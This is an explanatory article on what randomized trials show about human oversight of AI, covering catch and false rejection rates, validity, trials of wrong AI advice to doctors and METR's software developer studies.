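# What randomized trials can and cannot show about human oversight of AI

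## What is human oversight of AI, and what does a randomized trial of it measure?

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject, correct or stop them. Hospitals, software companies and courts rely on it, and some laws require it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk. The reasoning is that AI systems make mistakes, and a well-placed reviewer will catch many of them before they do harm.

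Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human overseers can miss wrong outputs, fail to step in effectively, and introduce errors and biases of their own. Randomized trials are the strongest common method for finding out how often these failures happen and whether a change to the checking makes them rarer. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people, cases or tasks to different treatments, much as in a drug trial.

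### Oversight and oversight interventions

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into two activities, monitoring the system for signs of trouble and intervening when the signs warrant it, for instance by correcting an output or halting a process. An oversight intervention, by contrast, is a change meant to improve the review, such as training, a warning, a confidence display or a different order of work.

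In a clinic, an AI drafts a report on a head scan, and a radiologist checks the draft against the images and corrects it before it reaches the patient's doctor. An oversight intervention could be software that requires the radiologist to record a reading of the scan before seeing the draft. In a code review, an AI agent proposes a change to a payment program, and an engineer approves it, edits it or sends it back. The intervention could be a label on every line that no test covers. In a court, a program rates how likely a defendant is to miss the trial date, and the judge deciding on release can depart from the rating. The intervention could be a training session for judges on when the rating tends to be wrong.

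All three are what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, where the overseer deals with single outputs. They also count slower forms as oversight, such as a developer watching for declining accuracy over many cases and retraining the system. Real-time oversight is the easiest to study in a trial, because one person makes many separate decisions that a researcher can score.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training overseers and of showing them the system's confidence as inconsistent. Both sound helpful, so common sense is a poor guide to which interventions work.

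### How a randomized trial works

To find out whether the write-your-reading-first rule helps, the hospital could run a randomized trial. It would pick radiologists at random to follow the rule, and the rest would carry on as before as the control group. On average, the two groups would be alike in skill, tiredness and caseload, and in everything nobody measured, so researchers could attribute a systematic difference in results to the rule. They couldn't do this if the hospital compared volunteers with everyone else, because radiologists who volunteer for extra work may already have been more careful.

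The researchers also have to choose what to randomize. If they randomize people, each radiologist works under one condition throughout. If they randomize cases, the same radiologist sees some drafts with a warning and some without, which requires fewer radiologists because each one serves as their own comparison. But doubts raised by the warnings can carry over to the drafts without them. In software trials, researchers often randomize tasks, such as fixing one bug. The choice also limits how much researchers can learn from a trial. Twenty radiologists who read 500 scans each make 10,000 decisions, but those decisions come from only twenty people, so an analysis that treats them as independent will make the results look far more precise than they are.

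The result of a trial is an effect size, usually the difference between the groups, with a confidence interval around it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians received six vignettes (short written cases that stand in for real ones) along with optional advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be, and it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

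The best single estimate of the effect is 7.6 points. If the trial were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect 95% of the time. This interval excludes zero, which is fair reason to think the cues helped. But the data are compatible with gains from 1.4 points, which might not justify installing the cues, to 13.9 points, which almost certainly would.

Researchers should first define the estimand, the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate. In the cues trial, it is roughly how much the cues change the average reasoning score of AI-trained physicians who work through vignettes with ChatGPT's advice, when that advice is wrong in half of the vignettes. The cues' effect on misdiagnoses in a hospital is a different estimand.

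### Three kinds of trial

Trials of people working with AI come in three kinds. Each kind answers a different question, and readers can easily mistake one answer for another.

An assistance trial compares people working with AI to people working without it, which shows a buyer whether people do better with the tool. In a well-known example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some physicians had a language model in addition to their usual resources and others had only the usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had nearly the same median score with the model (76%) as without it (74%). The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Much of what the model could offer evidently never reached the physicians' answers, but the trial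 could not test what would have helped.

Assistance trials can also make oversight look better than it is. Suppose an AI is right 96% of the time and a person working alone is right 90% of the time. If that person approves all of the AI's answers without reading them, the trial will record a gain of six percentage points even though no oversight has taken place.

A wrong-advice trial compares people given faulty AI output with people given sound output to measure how much damage errors do once they reach the overseer. It is the usual way to study automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. One example is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and those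 whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those with error-free suggestions. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

In an oversight-design trial, every group uses the AI and only the way of overseeing it differs, so the trial tests whether a particular change to the oversight helps. The cues trial by Qazi and colleagues is one example. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is another, in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for office writing. Some first had to answer questions about the plan, and a control group did not.

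Only an oversight-design trial tests an oversight intervention directly, because only that kind of trial randomly assigns the intervention. Much of the medical literature addresses other questions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which compares formats of AI explanation, points out that earlier studies of physicians with and without AI support had neglected how the explanations influence them.

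The kinds can overlap. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice for three of their six vignettes. An oversight-design trial generally needs wrong outputs for participants to catch, and planting them also means the researchers know for certain which outputs are wrong.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

An overseer can accept a wrong AI output or reject a correct one, so a trial needs to measure both errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the overseer rejects or wrongly changes. Many researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

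Take an invented system that produces 10,000 outputs, of which 400 are wrong. The organization that runs it introduces a new warning, and overseers become more alert:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 75% |
| Missed errors, out of 400 wrong outputs | 160 | 100 |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 5% |
| False rejections, out of 9,600 correct outputs | 192 | 480 |

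A trial that reported only the catch rate would make the warning look like a success, since missed errors fell by more than a third. Reporting only the false rejection rate would make it look like a failure, since overseers rejected two and a half times as many good outputs. Either result alone would be accurate but misleading. The warning prevents 60 missed errors but adds 288 false rejections, or 4.8 for each additional error caught. That tradeoff is well worth making if a missed error is an undetected brain hemorrhage and a false rejection takes a colleague five minutes to recheck. It may well not be if a false rejection means an unnecessary operation.

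The small change in the false rejection rate has a large effect because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. For the same reason, a combined accuracy score cannot replace the two rates. In the example, the warning lowers the share of outputs that overseers handle correctly from 96.5% to 94.2%. If a trial tested the same warning on cases where half the outputs were wrong, and overseers had the same catch and false rejection rates, the warning would raise their combined accuracy from 79% to 85%. The results point in opposite directions only because the researchers chose a different mix of cases. The headline result of the cues trial is a single score over vignettes, half of which contained planted errors, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching wrong advice and how much from keeping sound advice.

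The two rates together can also show whether overseers have become better judges or merely more suspicious. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough of it to act. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell wrong outputs from correct ones from how much evidence they need before rejecting one. The usual measure of the first is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

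*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. *d′* is 0.253 + 2.054 = 2.31 before the warning and 0.674 + 1.645 = 2.32 after it. On this model, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, the overseers have become more willing to reject outputs but are practically no better at telling good ones from bad.

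In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct, with several kinds of AI help. Showing them the AI's full output led to over-reliance. Showing two contrasting outputs as a debate seemed to reduce it, but on the sentences the AI had right, the debate brought no improvement over having no help. The paper suggests that people may have ignored the debate.

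*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on questions where the AI's confidence was low, people who saw its top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. That is a false rejection rate of 23% and a catch rate of 39%. People who rejected a wrong suggestion then gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Researchers should therefore specify whether a "catch" means that the overseer rejected the output or corrected it.

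Many studies leave out one of the two rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, chosen because they measured appropriate reliance on AI with objective metrics. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Some of the others had people answer alone first, and instead measured whether they switched to the AI's answer when the advice was correct and kept their own answer when the advice was wrong.

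### Four kinds of validity

A trial can be properly randomized and report both rates, yet still not support the conclusion its readers draw. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) classifies the possible failures using a framework that the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell published in 2002. The framework distinguishes four kinds of validity, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. The guidelines add a principle of transparency and 33 practical recommendations, but nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. They cover trials of AI access, so they fit assistance trials best, though the four kinds of validity also apply readily to oversight.

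**Construct validity** is the extent to which a trial measures what it claims to measure. For example, researchers might give judges a course on the flaws of risk scores, find from a questionnaire that the judges now trust the scores less, and report better oversight. But *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as a behavior, not a feeling or an attitude. The judges may now be overriding good scores along with bad ones, or they may feel uneasy but override none. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not much better, because someone who agrees may have reached the same answer alone. This is one reason 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis had people answer before seeing the advice.

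**Internal validity** concerns whether the intervention, rather than something else, caused the difference a trial finds. Suppose a company gives a new review checklist to a randomly chosen half of the engineers on each team. The checklist is useful, so they share it with colleagues in the control group, and the trial finds little or no effect even though the checklist works. Randomizing whole teams would have reduced sharing between the groups.

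Dropout can also bias a trial's results. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to four groups in turn, which should make the groups almost equal in size, yet 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the group that had to examine the plan's assumptions. If less patient participants left that group early, those who stayed may have been more careful reviewers from the start.

**External validity** is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. The review judges the experiment's internal validity strong but warns against applying its figures directly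 to practice. Radiologists can easily notice that something is wrong when an AI errs in three cases out of ten, but they may stop looking for errors if it errs in only one out of a hundred. The choice of participants also matters, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly lay people or online crowd workers.

**Statistical conclusion validity** is the degree to which the statistical evidence supports the claim. The guidelines suggest a strict threshold for new causal claims, a *p*-value below 0.005. (The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the intervention did nothing.) The cues trial's *p*-value was 0.016, which does not meet that threshold.

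Ghosh and colleagues report both kinds of error and conclude that the prompt about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". But the only significant difference in over-reliance was between that prompt and another, which asked what would happen if a step of the plan changed. Neither differed significantly from no prompt at all, so the what-if prompt may have increased over-reliance while the assumptions prompt did little.

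The assumptions group had the highest overall accuracy of the four groups in the raw data but the lowest in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. In the model, its odds of a correct judgment were less than half those of the control group. The order of all four groups was exactly reversed, and tasks with planted errors, which were harder in the raw data, came out easier in the model. This pattern is consistent with the outcome being coded backwards in the model, though it could have another cause. Until it is clear which analysis is right, the experiment gives no sound basis for choosing one prompt over another, or over no prompt.

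## What have trials in medicine shown about wrong AI advice and ways to help doctors catch it?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026), the wrong-advice trial mentioned above, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, and they could consult ChatGPT's advice on each case as well as conventional reference works. Half of them could read the advice as GPT-4o had written it. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

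Three physicians graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

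These averages understate the harm a wrong answer does on its own case, because the flawed-advice group still received sound advice on three of the six cases. If all of the harm fell on the other three, the loss there was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician. If flawed advice had no effect on those who never read it, the loss among those who did was about 20 points over all six cases, or 40 points on the three with errors. These rough figures distinguish the effect of offering flawed advice, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to install the tool, from the effect of reading it, which matters to someone designing the screen.

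The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed AI is worse than none. Comparing its scores with those from another trial cannot show this either, because nobody randomly assigned physicians between the trials, and differences in training, cases or grading could easily hide a real effect in either direction. For example, physicians without a language model in the trial by Goh and colleagues had a median score of 74%, almost the same as the 73.3% here, where the AI had errors in half of its advice.

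Because the trial had no untrained group, it also cannot show how much training helps. The physicians still lost 14 points after a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, which is close to what a hospital would teach to improve oversight.

### Is the problem AI advice or any wrong advice?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information has this effect on reasoning. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter, or hears one from a colleague, may also start looking for evidence that fits it. If the same thing happened in the trial, "automation bias" is the wrong name for the effect, because it didn't depend on the advice coming from AI.

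The trial cannot resolve this objection because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and differed only in whether that advice was wrong. Settling it would take a third group that received the same flawed text under the name of a human colleague. If that group scored as low as the physicians who thought the text came from ChatGPT, wrong information would explain the whole effect. If it scored higher, the difference would be the part of the effect due to attributing the advice to AI.

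Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a similar experiment before ChatGPT existed. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two of the eight cases, chosen at random.

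Wrong advice lowered accuracy sharply in both specialties, and the label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they still followed it. A questionnaire about trust would have missed this reliance.

This supports the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu but does not prove it. A nonsignificant difference does not rule out a real one, and among the internal and emergency physicians the *p*-value for the label was 0.081, so the label may still have a modest effect. The advice also came as short expert notes, very unlike the long, fluent answers of a current chatbot. If that fluency makes AI advice persuasive, this experiment would not have detected it.

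Doctors in the experiment also varied in how they handled wrong advice. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and 17% never did. Among radiologists, 28% always did and 28% never did. These groupings are crude because each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice, and some of the physicians would have missed the diagnosis without any advice. Still, an average catch rate may describe few of the individuals checking the advice.

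For people designing oversight, the objection matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If doctors make mistakes because they overestimate machines, teaching them about the machines' weaknesses should help. But if any ready-made answer leads them into mistakes, that training would address the wrong cause, and it would make more sense to have doctors form their own view before they see anyone else's.

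### What radiologists did with wrong suggestions

Radiology studies had found larger effects than these before language models reached the clinic. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category from the fictitious AI product mentioned above. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

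The radiologists were much less accurate on those 12. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group lost about 37 points, compared with 60 for the inexperienced group, but still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have seen how differently its radiologists would handle a wrong suggestion.

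The ten correct suggestions at the start make the experiment more like real work than a test in which errors appear immediately, because people who oversee a good system usually see it succeed many times before they see it fail.

An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. The study had only ten readers and used images chosen to contain many errors, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. But most attempts to improve oversight add something to the AI's output, such as a warning or an explanation, and there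 is no output to add it to when the AI misses a cancer.

### Telling doctors how far to trust each answer

The cues trial by Qazi and colleagues, from June 2026, tested a remedy for the problem their earlier trial measured. The researchers call the cues a behavioral nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without taking any option away. One cue, accuracy anchoring, gave physicians a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy so that they would begin with a realistic expectation. The other was a color-coded signal of how much confidence the advice on each case deserved.

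The two parts should work in different ways. A general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make a physician more or less willing to accept advice, but it can't show which advice is bad. In signal detection terms, it can move the threshold for rejecting an output but does not change *d′*. A color that changes from case to case can raise *d′* if it tracks the errors. The trial compared physicians who received both parts with physicians who received neither, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

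If the flawed advice did as much harm in this trial as in the earlier one, the nudge offset about half of it, with a gain of 7.6 points. The interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the nudge may have offset as little as a tenth of the harm or nearly all of it.

It is harder to tell from a single combined score how the nudge affected physicians when the AI's advice was sound. If the nudge changed nothing on the three cases with sound advice, it must have raised scores by about 15 points on the three flawed cases. But if it also made physicians suspicious of sound advice and lowered their scores by 4 points on those cases, the gain on the flawed cases would have been about 19 points, with the same average gain of 7.6 points. The difference matters to a hospital because, in the second scenario, the nudge would lower the average score wherever the AI was wrong in fewer than about one case in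 six.

The value of the result also depends on how the colors were set. In a trial with planted errors, the researchers know which advice is wrong. If the colors drew on that knowledge, the trial would show what physicians can do with a near-perfect warning that no hospital can get. A hospital could use colors computed without that knowledge, for example by asking other AI models to grade ChatGPT's advice.

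Even then, planted errors may make the signal look more accurate than it is. When researchers replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, another model will often flag the error, since it would probably have given the original answer. Other models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they were trained on much of the same text. A grader of this kind would therefore show green for some of the errors that physicians most need help catching. To find out how many, researchers would have to test the colors on errors that arose naturally, and report how often the color was wrong as well as how physicians scored.

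### Reminding doctors who is responsible

Hospitals and legislators often rely on simply telling doctors that the final decision is theirs. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this on 96 physicians recruited through a Chinese research platform. They diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination. After their first diagnosis of each case, the physicians saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and they could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

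One group read that physicians bear full responsibility for the outcome, and its final accuracy was 59.6%, against 59.2% in a control group that read nothing about responsibility. Another group read that physicians and the AI's developers share responsibility equally, and it scored 49.6%, a drop that fell just short of statistical significance. The group reminded about responsibility when physician and AI disagreed did best, scoring 71.7%, 12.5 points above the control group (interval 4.3 to 20.7).

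The null result for full responsibility matters because many rules on AI in medicine assume that accountability makes people careful. But a sentence on a screen is a weak substitute for the threat of a malpractice claim, and the interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10, so full responsibility could still help or hurt.

The 12.5-point gain may have come mainly from physicians accepting GPT-5.2's correct answers, which is useful but is not oversight. Physicians who received reminders when they disagreed with the AI changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, but the accuracy figures do not separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong. The gain therefore does not show that physicians caught more of the model's errors. The reminders also could not help with mistakes that physician and AI shared, because the software moved on to the next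 case when they agreed.

Liu and Wu report that a computer assigned 105 physicians to four groups by simple randomization, and that exactly 24 remained in each group after they excluded nine who failed attention checks. Simple randomization would produce such an even split about once in a thousand trials. The platform may have kept recruiting until every group was full, which is common in online research. But if it did, the groups were not formed purely by chance, and the result should be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

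### Letting the AI explain itself

An explanation should help a doctor catch wrong AI advice, because bad reasoning is easier to spot than a bad conclusion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The researchers didn't add errors to the answers because GPT-4 already made enough mistakes for the test.

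| Format of the AI's answer | GPT-4 alone correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

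Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed wrong advice just as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, although the paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Those who saw the reasoning did score higher overall, even after an adjustment for how often GPT-4 was right, apparently because they accepted good advice more readily. This advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but that analysis excluded much of the data.

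The ranked list produced the more striking result for oversight. Radiologists who saw one adopted its leading diagnosis in 80% of the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. This is surprising because doctors are taught to think in lists of possible diagnoses, partly to avoid settling on one too early, and a list from the AI would seem to encourage that. The AI's errors fell on different cases in each format, and those in the list may have been harder to recognize, but a 50-point gap seems too large for that to explain.

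A larger experiment on skin disease also found that AI help improved people's accuracy on average but made them worse on the cases the AI got wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 lay people judge whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each participant saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. When people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, they improved by 8.6 points on the images it had right and got worse by 14.6 points on those it had wrong. When a language model explained the prediction in plain words, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1.

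By these figures, the written explanation gives higher average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, as nearly any product on sale would be. A company that chose between the two displays by overall accuracy would therefore choose the explanation, and each of its AI's errors would do more harm than with the other display.

The same researchers gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in a photograph. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT's news service, reports that the physicians performed best with a bare prediction and were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance, but both claims are less certain than they sound. The physicians' gain was 8.1 points smaller with a written explanation than with a bare prediction, but the difference was far from significant (*p*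 = 0.27). Working alone, they put the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much more than 11 points, even if they had always followed it. The lay people had much more accuracy to lose because they started at almost 70%.

### Who should go first?

If wrong AI answers do harm because doctors see them before thinking about the case, the natural remedy is for doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Any disagreement is then obvious. But this takes longer and gives up some of the help that a good AI could provide at the start.

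*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, using GPT-4 with detailed instructions to act as a partner in diagnosis. In one group, the AI offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before the physician answered. In the other, the physician answered first and pasted that answer into the system along with the case. The system could then set out where its answer and the physician's agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis, and the physician had to keep or revise the original answer.

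Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. The interval for this 3.0-point difference runs from 1.7 points in favor of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favor of the AI going first. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the part of the score that covers the final diagnosis and next steps. It was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds a case against 688, though that difference could be chance.

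This is weaker evidence against the doctor-first rule than it appears, because the trial contained no planted errors and the AI alone averaged 87%, well above the 75% that physicians reached before they consulted it. When an AI is that much better than its users, the order that makes them follow it more will tend to produce higher scores. That order could still be worse for catching errors, which the trial was not designed to test. The closest evidence comes from the doctor-first group, where physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion.

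In the same skin experiment, Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters when physicians see the AI's suggestion. Some physicians diagnosed each image alone and then again with the suggestion. Others started with the suggestion and then reconsidered with it hidden, so both groups had seen the same information by the end. Their final accuracy differed by 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from 9 points in favor of one order to 5 points in favor of the other.

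The experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is better known for a finding about deference. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share the researchers classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI went first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's biomedical informatics department, where the lead author works, describes order as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. In their preprint, Xu and colleagues call the results on order "clear evidence" for letting the human go first.

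This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the groups were small and deference was loosely defined. Four kinds of explanation and two orders make eight groups of about 19 physicians each, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. Physicians were classed as deferential if they gave no correct answers on the images that the AI got wrong, and each physician saw only two or three of those. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have at least a 70% chance of being classed as deferential. Order may well affect deference, which would fit the anchoring account, but this measure is too noisy to show by how much.

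Neither trial gives a hospital good reason to expect that a doctor-first rule will make diagnoses more accurate, and neither measured the catch rate well enough to show whether the rule helps doctors catch AI errors. A better test would plant errors in the AI's advice on cases that physicians can usually solve unaided, so that wrong advice could lower their accuracy, and would report catch and false rejection rates for each order. It would also need to last longer than an hour, because doctors who must write down a diagnosis before every consultation may become careless about it over time.

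A hospital that adopts the rule anyway faces another risk, because Everett and colleagues found in their transcripts that the AI also anchors on the physician's answer. They checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's own diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI had gone first, and in 48% when the physician's answer was already in the conversation, even though the model had been instructed to disregard it. A doctor who asks for a second opinion may therefore get their own diagnoses back and become more confident in a wrong one. A simple software change would probably fix this. The software can send the case to the model without the doctor's answer, store the reply, and show it only once the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

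## What have trials in software engineering shown, and why did one of them break down?

The doctors in the medical trials worked on cases that researchers had prepared. In software engineering, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has instead randomized people's real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance trial with 16 developers that ran from February to June 2025. Its AI models are long outdated, so the headline figure is a poor guide to coding with AI today. But the trial also measured how far the developers misjudged their own work with AI, and that finding may stay relevant for longer.

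The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. AI can change which tasks people take on, and fixing the list in advance kept this from distorting the comparison. On the tasks with AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

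The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The 19% comes from a regression that allows for how hard each task was:

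log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time the task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast for doing the task without AI, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The proportional change in time is *e*ᵝ − 1, so a β of 0.174 means 19% longer. A plain comparison of average times would have given 34%, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers made their forecasts before the flips, so adjusting for them corrects some of that imbalance without adding a bias.

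The model treats the 246 tasks as independent, although only 16 people did them, so the interval is probably too narrow for developers in general. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that results vary between such trials about as much as they do in medicine and economics. It put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%, and found that a repeat of the trial could plausibly show tasks taking anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more.

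### How closely did the developers check the AI's code?

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In surveys at the end, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

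None of these figures measures how good the oversight was. Nobody recorded which suggestions were wrong, so the trial has no catch rate or false rejection rate. The closest thing to a quality check was that other developers typically reviewed the finished work. Revisions after that review took an average of 15 minutes for tasks with AI and 9 minutes for tasks without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

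When a trial measures only speed, the AI also looks better if nobody oversees it, because checking its output takes time. Going by the recordings, the slowdown would have shrunk from 19% to about 8% if the developers had accepted all of the AI's output without reading it and nothing else had changed.

### Can overseers report how well they are doing?

These developers were reasonably good at judging time. Their forecasts correlated with actual task times at about 0.6. The slowdown was 24% when calculated from the times they reported and 25% when calculated from the length of the screen recordings for the same tasks. They went wrong only in comparing how long a task took with how long it would have taken otherwise, which nobody could observe because each task was done only once.

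Overseers have a similar problem. An engineer can report how long a review took and how many errors she found, but not how many she missed, because a missed error looks to her like correct code. If it causes trouble months later, someone else may fix it without her knowing. Reviewers who believe they catch nearly all of an AI's mistakes have therefore mostly never seen how many they missed.

METR's trial measured beliefs about speed, so applying it to beliefs about errors is an inference. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes more direct evidence from an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. A company can still learn a lot by asking its reviewers what they check, what they skip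 and what confuses them, but it shouldn't treat their answers as an estimate of the catch rate.

### Why the second trial broke down

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the data did not reliably measure AI's effect on developers' productivity. They thought AI probably helped more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much more.

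The trial's main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The design required them to do about half of their submitted tasks without it, and a growing share declined to join. Developers who expected AI to help them most would have given up the most by joining, so the trial systematically missed them.

Developers who did join could withhold the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, which kept those tasks out of the randomization. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

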